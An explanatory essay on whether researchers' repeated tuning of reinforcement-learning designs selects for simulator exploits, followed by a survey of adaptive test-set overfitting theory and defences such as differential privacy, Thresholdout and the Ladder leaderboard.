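# Does repeated tuning by researchers select for simulator exploits?

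## Training a policy and tuning the design around it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers do much of this work in simulators, where a robot can fall without being damaged. They train a program, look at its score, change something about the set-up and train again, then keep whichever version scored best. The question is whether this process tends to select programs that score well by exploiting errors in the simulator and would fail outside it. There is a similar problem in ordinary machine learning, where people who repeatedly choose models on the same test data may end up with models that fit the accidents of that data. At least one case in robotics looks like simulator exploitation. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*,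 Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) let software tune the settings of an agent whose task was to make a simulated cheetah run. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead, fast enough to crash the simulator.

### A walking robot and its settings

A simulator is a program that computes, in small time steps, how a body moves when forces act on it. A standard example is Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a flat two-legged figure with seven body parts and six hinges, which runs on the physics engine MuJoCo. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives 17 numbers for the positions and speeds of the body parts and sends back six torques, one per hinge. The policy is the rule that maps the 17 numbers to the six torques. It is often a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the reward it receives.

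After every step the walker receives a reward of one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and stops early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tips by more than about 57 degrees. Over a full episode, a walker that stands still collects about 1,000 points, and one that walks at two metres a second collects about 3,000. At the default penalty weight of 0.001, full torque on all six hinges for the whole episode subtracts only six points, so anyone who wants a calm gait has to raise the weight.

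A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training starts and that training does not change. One example is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the network's parameters. Agents that plan with learned predictions of the body's motion also have a planning horizon, the number of steps they look ahead. For the walker, 30 steps is about a quarter of a second. The weight on effort is, strictly speaking, part of the task rather than the learning method, and in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object in principle to adjusting a problem so that a candidate solution does better on it. In practice, researchers tune this weight along with the hyperparameters.

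A design is a full set of such choices, including the hyperparameters, reward function, network architecture and random seed. Training under one fixed design is the inner loop, and searching over designs is the outer loop. The search budget, k, is the number of designs someone evaluates before choosing one.

The simulator stands in for the target, the setting where somebody wants the policy to work. For the walker, that might be a two-legged machine in a warehouse, though often nobody has built the machine. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, describe the MuJoCo tasks as a surrogate for real-world performance, which is what people want to improve. The surrogate is rough, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic. A simulator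 exploit is behaviour that scores well because of a flaw or artefact of the simulator but would not succeed in the target.

### One turn of the outer loop

Suppose a researcher starts with a horizon of 30 steps, a moderate learning rate and the default effort penalty. She trains three policies that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the network's starting parameters and the walker's initial wobble. Their returns are 1,600, 2,100 and 2,900. She watches the videos, sees the walker dragging a leg, raises the effort penalty and trains three more. Raising the penalty changes the reward, so she can't compare the new returns with the old ones and needs another measure, perhaps the distance covered or her own opinion of the gait. After trying forty more designs, she publishes the best one.

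Real projects look much like this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated versions of the loop, which it describes as propose, train, evaluate, revise, and which is jokingly called "graduate student descent". In one of the automated methods, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that must press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never did, so the method had the model revise the best one. In *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020), the researchers saw that a simulated cheetah tended to turn upside down as it sped up, so they gave its inclination more weight in the reward and ended the run once the body tipped past 90 degrees.

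Complete notes on such a search are rare, but *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) includes some, again for the cheetah. A larger network, normalised observations, more exploration at the start and a few other changes raised the score from 3,512 to 7,622. About 69 other experiments failed, and many changes lowered the score to between 1,700 and 1,900. A reader who saw only the 7,622 could not tell that k was above 70.

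Professional norms also favor publishing the best result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the previous best score on a benchmark.

### Choices that nobody logs

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience spend an hour on a toy task, in which an agent has to find water and food on a small grid. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average and submitted one. Of the 22 who had tried several and whose final choice was sound at least in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.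 This is a lenient test of overfitting, because one better reward function on one algorithm is enough and the researchers set aside the algorithm that the participant had actually used.

In autonomous driving, too, all eight author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail fully described the problem it addressed.

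Restarts go unreported just as easily. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases contain routines that search for the best random seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who pick which seeds to report can also run into a multiple-comparisons problem without noticing, because with enough attempts, one will look good by chance.

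Researchers also choose the environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a "designer's curse", in which the inventors of an algorithm work on it for months and, in that time, find the tasks that suit it and drop the ones that don't. The simulator version may also count as a choice, since *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the MuJoCo version made a significant difference in replicating other people's papers.

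Later papers inherit this tuning when they copy default hyperparameters from released code. Somebody tuned those defaults, probably on a small set of simulated tasks. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) compares its own tuning with that of two published baselines, one that had 810 tuning runs and another whose tuning was never reported. A student who downloads such code and tries three changes would report a search of three configurations, which leaves out the earlier tuning. The MuJoCo tasks have appeared in hundreds of papers, if not thousands, according to the Farama Foundation, and reviewers who expect a new best score add another round of selection. The true k behind a published policy is therefore usually unknown, and larger than it appears from the paper.

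### Training, validation and test data

In ordinary machine learning, researchers keep this kind of search in check by splitting their data. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, compare designs on the validation data, and use the test data only at the end to estimate how the chosen model will do on new cases. The validation and test sets are both holdouts, meaning data kept out of training and used to estimate performance. Public benchmarks use a simpler version. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarizes it as letting researchers do whatever they like with the training set, then ranking the models on the test set.

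Problems arise when researchers query the same holdout many times. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. If scientists test enough colours for a link to acne, one will eventually pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Those tests could have been planned in advance, whereas adaptive reuse means choosing later queries to the same holdout based on earlier answers, as when a researcher sees that an effort weight of 0.01 did well and therefore tries 0.02. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from this reuse and disappears on fresh data from the same source.

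A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it acts, and Patterson and colleagues point out that the field either splits training and test data differently or doesn't split them at all. Researchers usually use random seeds as a substitute for that split. Eimer and colleagues soundly recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results on another, but both sets run in the same simulator.

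### Lucky scores and faulty simulators

Selection on noise means choosing a design because its measured score was lucky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how much luck can affect scores. It reports ten runs of one algorithm on the simulated cheetah, with identical hyperparameters and different random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A researcher who saw the same difference between two designs would have concluded that one was better, but here only the seeds differed.

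A wider search makes this worse. Patterson and colleagues give the example of comparing 100 or 1,000 identical configurations. The best measured score rises with the number of configurations, even though none is better than another. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the bias shrinks as researchers run more seeds per configuration. Researchers can check for the bias directly by rerunning the winning configuration on seeds not used to select it. Eimer and colleagues did this for a tuning program that had used a single seed on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task. The average result, where lower is better, rose from about 71 on the tuning seed to about 341 on the new seeds.

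Selection on flaws means choosing a design because the policy it yields exploits a simulator flaw. Walker2D had a flaw that could be exploited this way. From version 2, released in 2018, until version 5 corrected it, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Suppose one of the researcher's forty designs produces a gait that skids on the right foot and covers more ground than ordinary walking. Testing it on a hundred fresh seeds would confirm that its high score isn't luck, because every run uses the same two feet. But the gait would fail on a robot with equal friction on both feet, and quite possibly in version 5 too. A single score can reflect both luck and skidding, and separating their contributions takes a more formal treatment.

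The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes a similar distinction that Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, draws for ordinary prediction. Adaptive overfitting shows up on a new sample from the same source, while what Recht calls contextual overfitting concerns new data that differ from the old. The comparison with simulator flaws is loose, because a model can do badly on different data even if nobody's search favoured that weakness.

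### Telling the outer loop's part from training's

An exploit in a published policy does not by itself show that the outer loop selected for it, because training alone can produce one. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. An algorithm that maximises return may well find a loophole under the first design a researcher tries. If all forty of the researcher's designs yield the skidding gait, choosing among them did not make that gait more likely to be published.

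Evidence that the outer loop selects for exploits would be that exploits are more common among the policies it selects than among all the policies trained. Suppose skidding turns up in four of forty designs. If somebody repeats the whole search 20 times and the winner skids in 15 of them, selection has raised the rate from 10% to 75%. One search yields only one winner, so the test requires repeated searches, or at least a look at the top few policies from each search.

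*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports on 67 policies trained on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, with some flailing wildly. These results provide almost no evidence about selection, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on that benchmark were zero, so the low scorers moved unnaturally too. The nine policies do show that the reward function is weak, since two hand-scripted policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, scored about as well.

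If early designs that skid score well, the researcher tries more designs like them, so skidding becomes more common among all the trained policies before she makes a final choice. Comparing the selected policies with all the trained ones then understates the effect of her tuning. When the search is adaptive in this way, a better baseline is the first batch of designs, or a set drawn at random without using the scores.

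The outer loop can also remove exploits. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving work, and they suspect that trial and error had removed them, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles for points will change the reward. The researchers who penalised their cheetah for tipping over made a similar change. People can make such corrections if they watch the behaviour and recognise what is wrong with it, but a tuning program that is given only the return cannot. Knox and colleagues add that subtle loopholes are harder to find by watching.

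## How repeated use of a test set overfits it

Most of the theory about how much luck can add to a selected score concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as spam and ordinary mail. A test set holds n labelled cases, and a classifier's score is the share of them it gets right. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right in the whole population the test cases came from. The gap between score and true accuracy tends to grow with k, the number of models a researcher scores, but it depends far more on whether she sees any scores before she settles on the final model.

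### Models fixed in advance

If researchers choose a single classifier before drawing the test set, each test case is like a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with a probability equal to the classifier's true accuracy. The score is the average of n tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 test cases, the probability of a difference greater than 1.4 percentage points is at most 5%.

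With k classifiers, the chance that at least one gets a misleading score is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives this limit as 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting it to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)), an error of order √(log k / n).

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, extra models increase the error bound only slightly. With 10,000 test cases, there is a 95% chance that every score lies within 2.2 points of its true value for 400 models, 2.5 points for 10,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method of estimating the best score can have a worst-case error of smaller order than √(log k / n).

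### Why looking at the scores breaks the argument

Now suppose the researcher scores k models and uses the results to build model k+1. Hoeffding's inequality no longer covers that last model. For any one model, only a few of the possible test sets give a badly misleading score, and the inequality limits how often a random draw produces one of them. But which test sets are misleading depends on the model, so a researcher who has seen scores from this test set can end up, knowingly or not, with a model that scores too well on it.

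We can repair the argument by counting every model she might have ended up with. A score on n cases takes one of n+1 values, so k scores have at most (n+1)^k combinations. If she follows a definite procedure, each combination leads her to one final model. A union bound over all those models gives an error of order √(k log n / n), with k now outside the logarithm. For 400 scores on 10,000 cases, the bound is 43 points, which is almost no guarantee. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give a slightly tighter order, √(k/n), and describe the change from the fixed case as an exponential loss in k.

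A simple procedure overfits by an amount of order √(k/n), so the upper bound is not high merely because the counting is crude.

### The majority-vote attack

Suppose the test set has 10,000 cases, each labeled yes or no by a fair coin toss. The labels are unpredictable, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. The attack below is a slightly stronger version of one by Blum and Hardt. It flips the losing classifiers' predictions instead of dropping those classifiers.

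The attacker first submits k classifiers that guess at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is half a percentage point here. One might get 50.6% and another 49.7%.

She keeps the classifiers that beat 50% and reverses every answer of those that fell short, so 49.7% becomes 50.3%. Every classifier now scores at least 50%. Values on a bell curve lie an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its centre, so the classifiers score about 50.4% on average.

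Finally, she builds a new classifier that answers each case by a majority vote of the k old ones. On any given test case, each vote has about a 50.4% chance of being right, independently of the others. With 400 votes, the expected number of correct ones is 201.6, which is 1.6 more than half, and the standard deviation is 10. The expected number is therefore 0.16 standard deviations above half, so the majority is right about 56% of the time, which is the share of a bell curve that lies above a point 0.16 standard deviations below its centre. In general, the majority vote's score is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

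On new cases the vote is right half the time, the same as random guessing, because the scores carried information only about the labels of these 10,000 cases.

| Models scored (k) | Ceiling on the best of k models fixed in advance | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.2% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 78.8% | 50% |

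Picking the best of 400 random guesses gives a score of no more than about 52%, because it uses one lucky result and discards the other 399. The vote benefits a little from chance in each of the 400. It also needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can choose all 400 random classifiers before seeing any scores, and only the final vote depends on the results. On a second test set, that vote would score about 50%.

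Blum and Hardt ran their version on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards a public score, and the attacker did not need to know which 4,000. As the number of submissions grew, the vote's public score kept improving, while its results on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance. Rounding the published scores does little to stop the attack, which works as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√n for n labels, or 1.6 points for 4,000. Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places. In the lecture slides *Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023), Smith and Ullman show a variant that gives more weight to classifiers whose scores are further from 50%. After 100 queries on 1,000 labels, the variant's score overestimates its accuracy by about 10 points, which matches the formula for the plain vote.

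### How many test cases adaptive queries need

Measuring classification accuracy is an example of a statistical query, a request for the population average of a quantity that can be computed for each case. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) ask how large a sample must be to answer k such queries, all to within a tolerance τ, when the analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

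If an analyst fixes k queries in advance, a sample of order log k / τ² is enough to answer them all to within τ. If she chooses them adaptively and gets plain sample averages as answers, the sample must grow in proportion to k, so in the worst case reusing the data saves nothing over collecting fresh data for every query. But if a program adds suitable random noise to each answer, the required sample grows only as √k, apart from logarithmic factors. This works because the noise obscures the small deviations that an attacker would otherwise collect.

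With plain averages, the error grows as √k over k adaptive queries if the sample size is fixed, whereas with noisy answers, the sample size must grow as √k to keep the error fixed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, n cases therefore support about n adaptive queries with plain averages and about n² with noise.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that handles a number of queries exponential in n, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible cases, which doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. This raised the question of whether a fast method could also handle more than n² queries.

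Almost certainly, no efficient program can accurately answer much more than the order of n² adaptive queries from a sample of n data points, which adding noise to the answers already achieves. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved a limit of about n³ queries. A few months later, *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to about n². Both results assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

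Hardt and Ullman's proof constructs an analyst who knows the population but not which n cases the answering program holds. She identifies them with a fingerprinting code, which was invented to trace pirated films. The seller puts a different pattern of marks into each customer's copy, so that if several customers mix their copies to blur the marks, the seller can still identify at least one of them. In the proof, the hidden cases take the place of the customers, and the program's answers take the place of the pirated film. The analyst encrypts her queries so that the program can evaluate them only on the cases it holds. From about n² accurate answers she can identify one case, which she excludes from her later queries before starting again. After nearly n rounds, the program has only a few unidentified cases left to base its answers on, and she can easily find a query that it gets badly wrong.

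Steinke and Ullman saved a factor of n by using an interactive code. They compare it to a television series, where the company can cut off each pirate as soon as it identifies them and trace the rest from later episodes.

The cases must also have enough attributes that the number of possible cases outgrows any fixed power of n. Otherwise a large sample looks much like the population and every average is accurate. Hardt and Ullman give genome studies as an example of data with far more attributes than cases, since they often cover a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome. If the number of attributes is of order n², Steinke and Ullman no longer need the cryptographic assumption, and their result holds even with unlimited computing power.

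For a test set of 10,000 cases, n² is 100 million. Few teams will score that many models, although the constants these theorems leave out could make the actual limit much lower. The plain-average limit of about n queries matters more in practice, because most people who tune models see the plain score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that leaderboards which rank models on many criteria can also require the √k sample size, even if they report only the best results so far.

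### Counting bits instead of models

The patched argument counted all the models that the feedback could lead to. Less feedback means fewer such models, which lowers the ceiling. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turns this into a general rule. If everything an analyst has learned from the holdout fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b different things she could have learned, and each leads to one choice of model. If a model fixed in advance has probability β of getting a misleading score, the model she chooses has probability at most 2^b·β of getting one.

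Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, the rule gives an error of order √(b/n). With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, ten bits of feedback allow at most 2.3 points of overfitting, and a hundred bits allow at most 6.0. The majority-vote attack with 400 classifiers uses 400 bits, because the attacker needs to know only whether each one beat 50%. The bound for 400 bits is 12 points and the attack achieves 6, so the bound is within a factor of two of what an attacker can do. An exact score on 10,000 cases can carry about 13 bits, which is why holdout methods such as Thresholdout and the Ladder restrict what they report.

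A well-known published model may draw on thousands of scores from other people's papers, and nobody has a record of that feedback. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, get around this by measuring the length of the finished recipe for the model. They imagine a referee who fell asleep when the test set was created, and so knows everything known by then and nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the fewest bits this referee would need to reproduce its result.

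The set of b-bit recipes that the referee could follow does not depend on the test set, so a union bound over all 2^b of them is valid however the researchers found theirs, and it doesn't require knowing k. The recipe leaves out the network's millions of trained parameters, because the referee can train a new network from a random start and should get a similar result. Earlier attempts that counted parameters or lines of code produced bounds above 100%.

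The count depends heavily on what the referee already knows. The instruction "Train with momentum 0.9" can be short because momentum was a familiar technique before ImageNet, a much-used collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. But the recipe has to include a full explanation of Batch Normalization. Researchers invented that technique after the test set existed, and it may have caught on precisely because it raised scores on sets like this one.

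Arora and Zhang wrote such a recipe in 426 bits for ResNet-152, an image classifier. The model's five best guesses missed the correct category for 4.49% of 50,000 test photographs. Their upper bound on the true error rate is 7.39%, with 95% confidence. For DenseNet-264, a similar model, the recipe took 362 bits, the measured error rate was 5.29%, and the bound was 8.08%.

These counts involve some judgement. They assume that the referee knows AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of deep learning, on the grounds that its designers seem to have developed it on an earlier dataset. Without that assumption, and with a less generous way of measuring English text, the ResNet recipe takes 1,032 bits and the bound rises to 9.49%. Even the lower figure allows a true error rate about 65% above the measured one. Still, a bound based on the number of models scored would not rule out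 any error rate, because researchers worldwide have done so much tuning on ImageNet.

Tuning choices take few bits to describe. A team that reports the best of 1,024 random seeds has to tell the referee which seed to use, which adds ten bits. Choosing one of the forty walker designs adds fewer than six. If the researcher scores each design on enough episodes, luck can therefore add only a little to the winner's score. These bounds don't cover simulator flaws such as the walker's uneven feet, because they limit only the gap between a model's score and what the same model would get on fresh data from the same source.

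### Attackers and ordinary researchers

The upper bounds hold however an analyst chooses her models, but the lower bounds come from analysts who deliberately overfit. Hardt and Ullman's analyst already knows the population and encrypts her questions, unlike a researcher tuning a learning rate. The majority vote pools hundreds of classifiers that no one would seriously submit. The theorems don't determine whether a researcher who scores 400 sensible models on 10,000 cases will overfit by six points or by hardly anything.

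Feldman and colleagues remark that if the pessimistic bound described practice, holdouts would be much less useful than they are. They also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started from a good classifier, used only its two most likely categories for each photograph, and took a weighted vote. After 5,000 queries it gained about 3 points, while the formula for coin-flip labels gives 10 points for the same number of queries and photographs. Some of the difference comes from the number of categories, since they prove that the queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grow at least in proportion to that number.

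Reusing a test set also inflates the score less when the classifier is good, because fewer cases are left to chance. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of cases that remain hard to classify. If only 500 of the 10,000 cases were toss-ups and the attacker knew which ones, a vote of 400 classifiers would get 76% of them right instead of 50%. This would raise the overall score by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.3 when every label is a coin flip.

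People can do what the attacker does without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which an analyst wants to combine d measurements into one index with the highest possible average. She checks whether each measurement averages above or below zero in her sample, gives it a positive or negative weight accordingly, and adds them up. If the data are pure noise, every such index has a true average of zero, but hers will average about √(2d/(πn)) in the sample. This is the expression in the formula for the vote, with d in place of k. Few people would call this an attack, since analysts commonly choose variables by how they did in a sample and then fit a model to the same sample.

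Tuning can take the same form. Suppose the researcher with the walking robot tests a hundred small changes, one at a time and on the same few seeds, and then adopts every change that raised the return. Part of each gain is luck, and combining the changes adds up the luck, much as the vote does. But unlike the attacker's random classifiers, some of her changes do help, and the proportion varies between projects. Allouah and Duchi ran majority-vote attacks on current language-model benchmarks and produced large gaps between performance on the reused test data and on data they had held back, but they leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development.

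## Holdouts and leaderboards that limit what they reveal

The organizers of a test set can protect it against the majority-vote attack and keep it useful for longer by adding noise to the scores or publishing fewer of them. There are proofs that both measures work, and the proofs for noise come from data privacy research.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its patients who smoke without revealing whether any particular patient does. It can add a little random noise to the figure. If the noise is large compared with one patient's effect on the figure, the published number is almost equally likely whether or not that patient smokes.

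Differential privacy is the exact version of this idea. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one entry, and for any set A of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ A] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one entry can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, changing one person's entry multiplies the probability of any output by at most about 1.01.

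The entries in a test set are labelled cases, and changing one of n cases moves a classifier's score by at most 1/n. The usual remedy is to add Laplace noise, which follows a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. If the noise has average size σ, one noisy score has ε = 1/(σn). On 10,000 cases, noise averaging about one percentage point gives an ε of about 0.01.

Privacy losses add up over repeated answers. If each of k answers has parameter ε, the combined parameter is at most kε, and if a small δ is allowed, it grows only about as √k·ε. This is why the required sample grows as √k when answers are noisy.

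The guarantee also covers anything computed from the answers. If a researcher sees the test set only through differentially private scores, her next model is also a differentially private function of the test set, however she responds to those scores.

### The transfer theorem

To see why privacy prevents overfitting, suppose she picks a model this way with an ε of 0.01, then repeats the whole process with one test case replaced by a fresh one. Her choice of model has almost the same distribution as before, so the chance that the chosen model gets the removed case right changes by at most about 1%. But the removed case is now unseen data, so on average her model can do only about 1% better on the test set than on new data.

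Some experts already knew this much, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. But a good average can hide rare large failures, and over thousands of queries one of them is likely to occur. Their transfer theorem limits the probability of a large gap. Bassily and colleagues later tightened it, and Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, gives their version in a compact form. Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure that takes a sample S of n independent cases and returns a function f with values between 0 and 1, such as a model's error on each case. Write R_S(f) for the average of f over the sample and R(f) for its average over the population. If ε < 1/3, δ < ε/4 and n ≥ ln(4ε/δ)/ε², then

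Pr[ |R_S(f) − R(f)| > 18ε ] < δ/ε.

A model chosen through a differentially private procedure will almost certainly do about as well on the population as on the sample. Like the earlier bounds, this theorem does not cover simulator flaws.

Dwork and colleagues' proof for the case δ = 0 uses Bayes' rule. Seeing the output changes a particular sample's probability by the same factor as knowing that sample would change the output's probability. Privacy keeps this factor small for most samples, so the researcher can treat her analysis almost as if she had made all her decisions before drawing the data.

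The theorem is much more informative about how the error scales than about how large it is. For 10,000 cases and a 5% chance of failure, the smallest ε it allows is about 0.021, and its limit on the error is 18 times that, or 38 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4 points for a single model fixed in advance. Lowering the theorem's limit to three points would require about 1.6 million test cases.

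### Thresholdout

On most queries to a holdout, the model does about as well as it does on data the researcher already has. Dwork and colleagues present Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* as a way to answer those queries while revealing almost nothing about the holdout. The researcher can use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through a program. The program has a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and it works as follows.

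1. Before the first query, the program adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T, which gives a working threshold.
2. The researcher submits a query, such as a classifier whose accuracy she wants to know. If the budget has run out, she gets no answer.
3. Otherwise the program computes the classifier's average accuracy on the training set and on the holdout. It compares the difference with the working threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
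4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training accuracy. She could have computed that herself, so all she learns about the holdout is that the two averages roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout accuracy plus noise of scale σ, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

With a threshold of four points, a classifier that scores 92% in training and 91% on the holdout gets the answer 92%. One that scores 99% and 90% gets an answer such as 90.6%, and the budget falls by one. Without the noise in the comparison, a researcher could find the exact holdout average by submitting queries that fall just above and just below the threshold.

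The privacy loss depends on B and hardly at all on the number of queries. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for m queries and a tolerance τ, a holdout of order √B · ln(m)/τ² is enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Without the √B, this is the sample size needed for m queries fixed in advance. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as B stays well below n². The guarantee lasts until the researcher has submitted B queries whose training average is off by more than τ/2.

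This suits an analyst who seldom overfits her training data, but it suits deep learning less well. Large neural networks often get nearly all their training cases right, so almost every query would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate could instead come from a separate validation set that the researcher reuses freely. Her queries would then use up her budget only once she had overfitted that set.

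They tested the method on synthetic data with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 attributes. Every attribute was random noise and every label a coin toss, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard deviation in each, then built a classifier that took a vote across up to 500 of them. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

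A short calculation reproduces the size of the error. About 5% of pure-noise attributes pass such a test, or roughly 500 out of 10,000. Their agreement with the label averages about 1.5 standard deviations above chance, and a vote of these 500 attributes is right about 63% of the time on the holdout. Checking each attribute on the holdout gave no protection because the analyst scored the result on the same holdout. Dwork and colleagues add that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap, two standard ways of reusing data, would have solved the problem.

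When the analyst used Thresholdout to check results against the holdout, with a threshold of four percentage points, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice at settings where nobody has proved that it does.

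The same paper contains a simpler method, SparseValidate, which needs no noise. It answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "does this model overfit?", and stops after B answers of "yes". A sequence of m answers with at most B "yes" answers can take only about m^B forms, so it holds about B·log₂ m bits. The rule that counts bits of feedback then limits the overfitting.

### The Ladder

The organiser of a competition needs even less than this, because showing who is winning only requires an accurate score for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to meet this weaker requirement. The organiser sets a step η. When a new submission beats the displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the displayed score stays the same. With a step of one point and a displayed best of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6%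 changes nothing, and one that scores 81.7% raises the display to 82%.

The proof counts the bits needed to write down all the feedback from k submissions. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a step of η allows at most about 1/η records. Noting when each record happened and what it was captures all the feedback, and takes about (1/η)·log₂(4k/η) bits. A larger step means fewer bits and so less overfitting, but it also hides larger improvements. The best compromise is a step of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which gives an error of the same order. The error is the largest gap, at any time in the competition, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far.

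For 10,000 cases and 400 submissions, the Ladder's bound is about 16 points at 95% confidence, compared with 43 for 400 plain scores. That bound uses a step of five or six points, and no organiser would want a leaderboard that moved in steps that large. With a million submissions, the bound rises only to about 19 points. These figures are all ceilings for the worst case.

Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version without a fixed step. It displays a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. The required improvement shrinks when the two models make mostly the same mistakes, which is common late in a competition. This rule is a heuristic that the theorem does not cover. In their test on 4,000 random labels, the attacker combined only the submissions that had set a record, which is the better strategy against the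 Ladder. The displayed score still stayed within the range expected for the best of k random guesses. Each record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker sees only about log k records.

They then replayed a real competition, Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction challenge, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Kaggle had used 3,600 test cases for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final, private one. The Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboards as Kaggle. Within the top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped on the private leaderboard, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order on the public one. Neither change was statistically significant. The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does not harm honest participants, but it gives almost no evidence that they need it, because the original competition had little overfitting.

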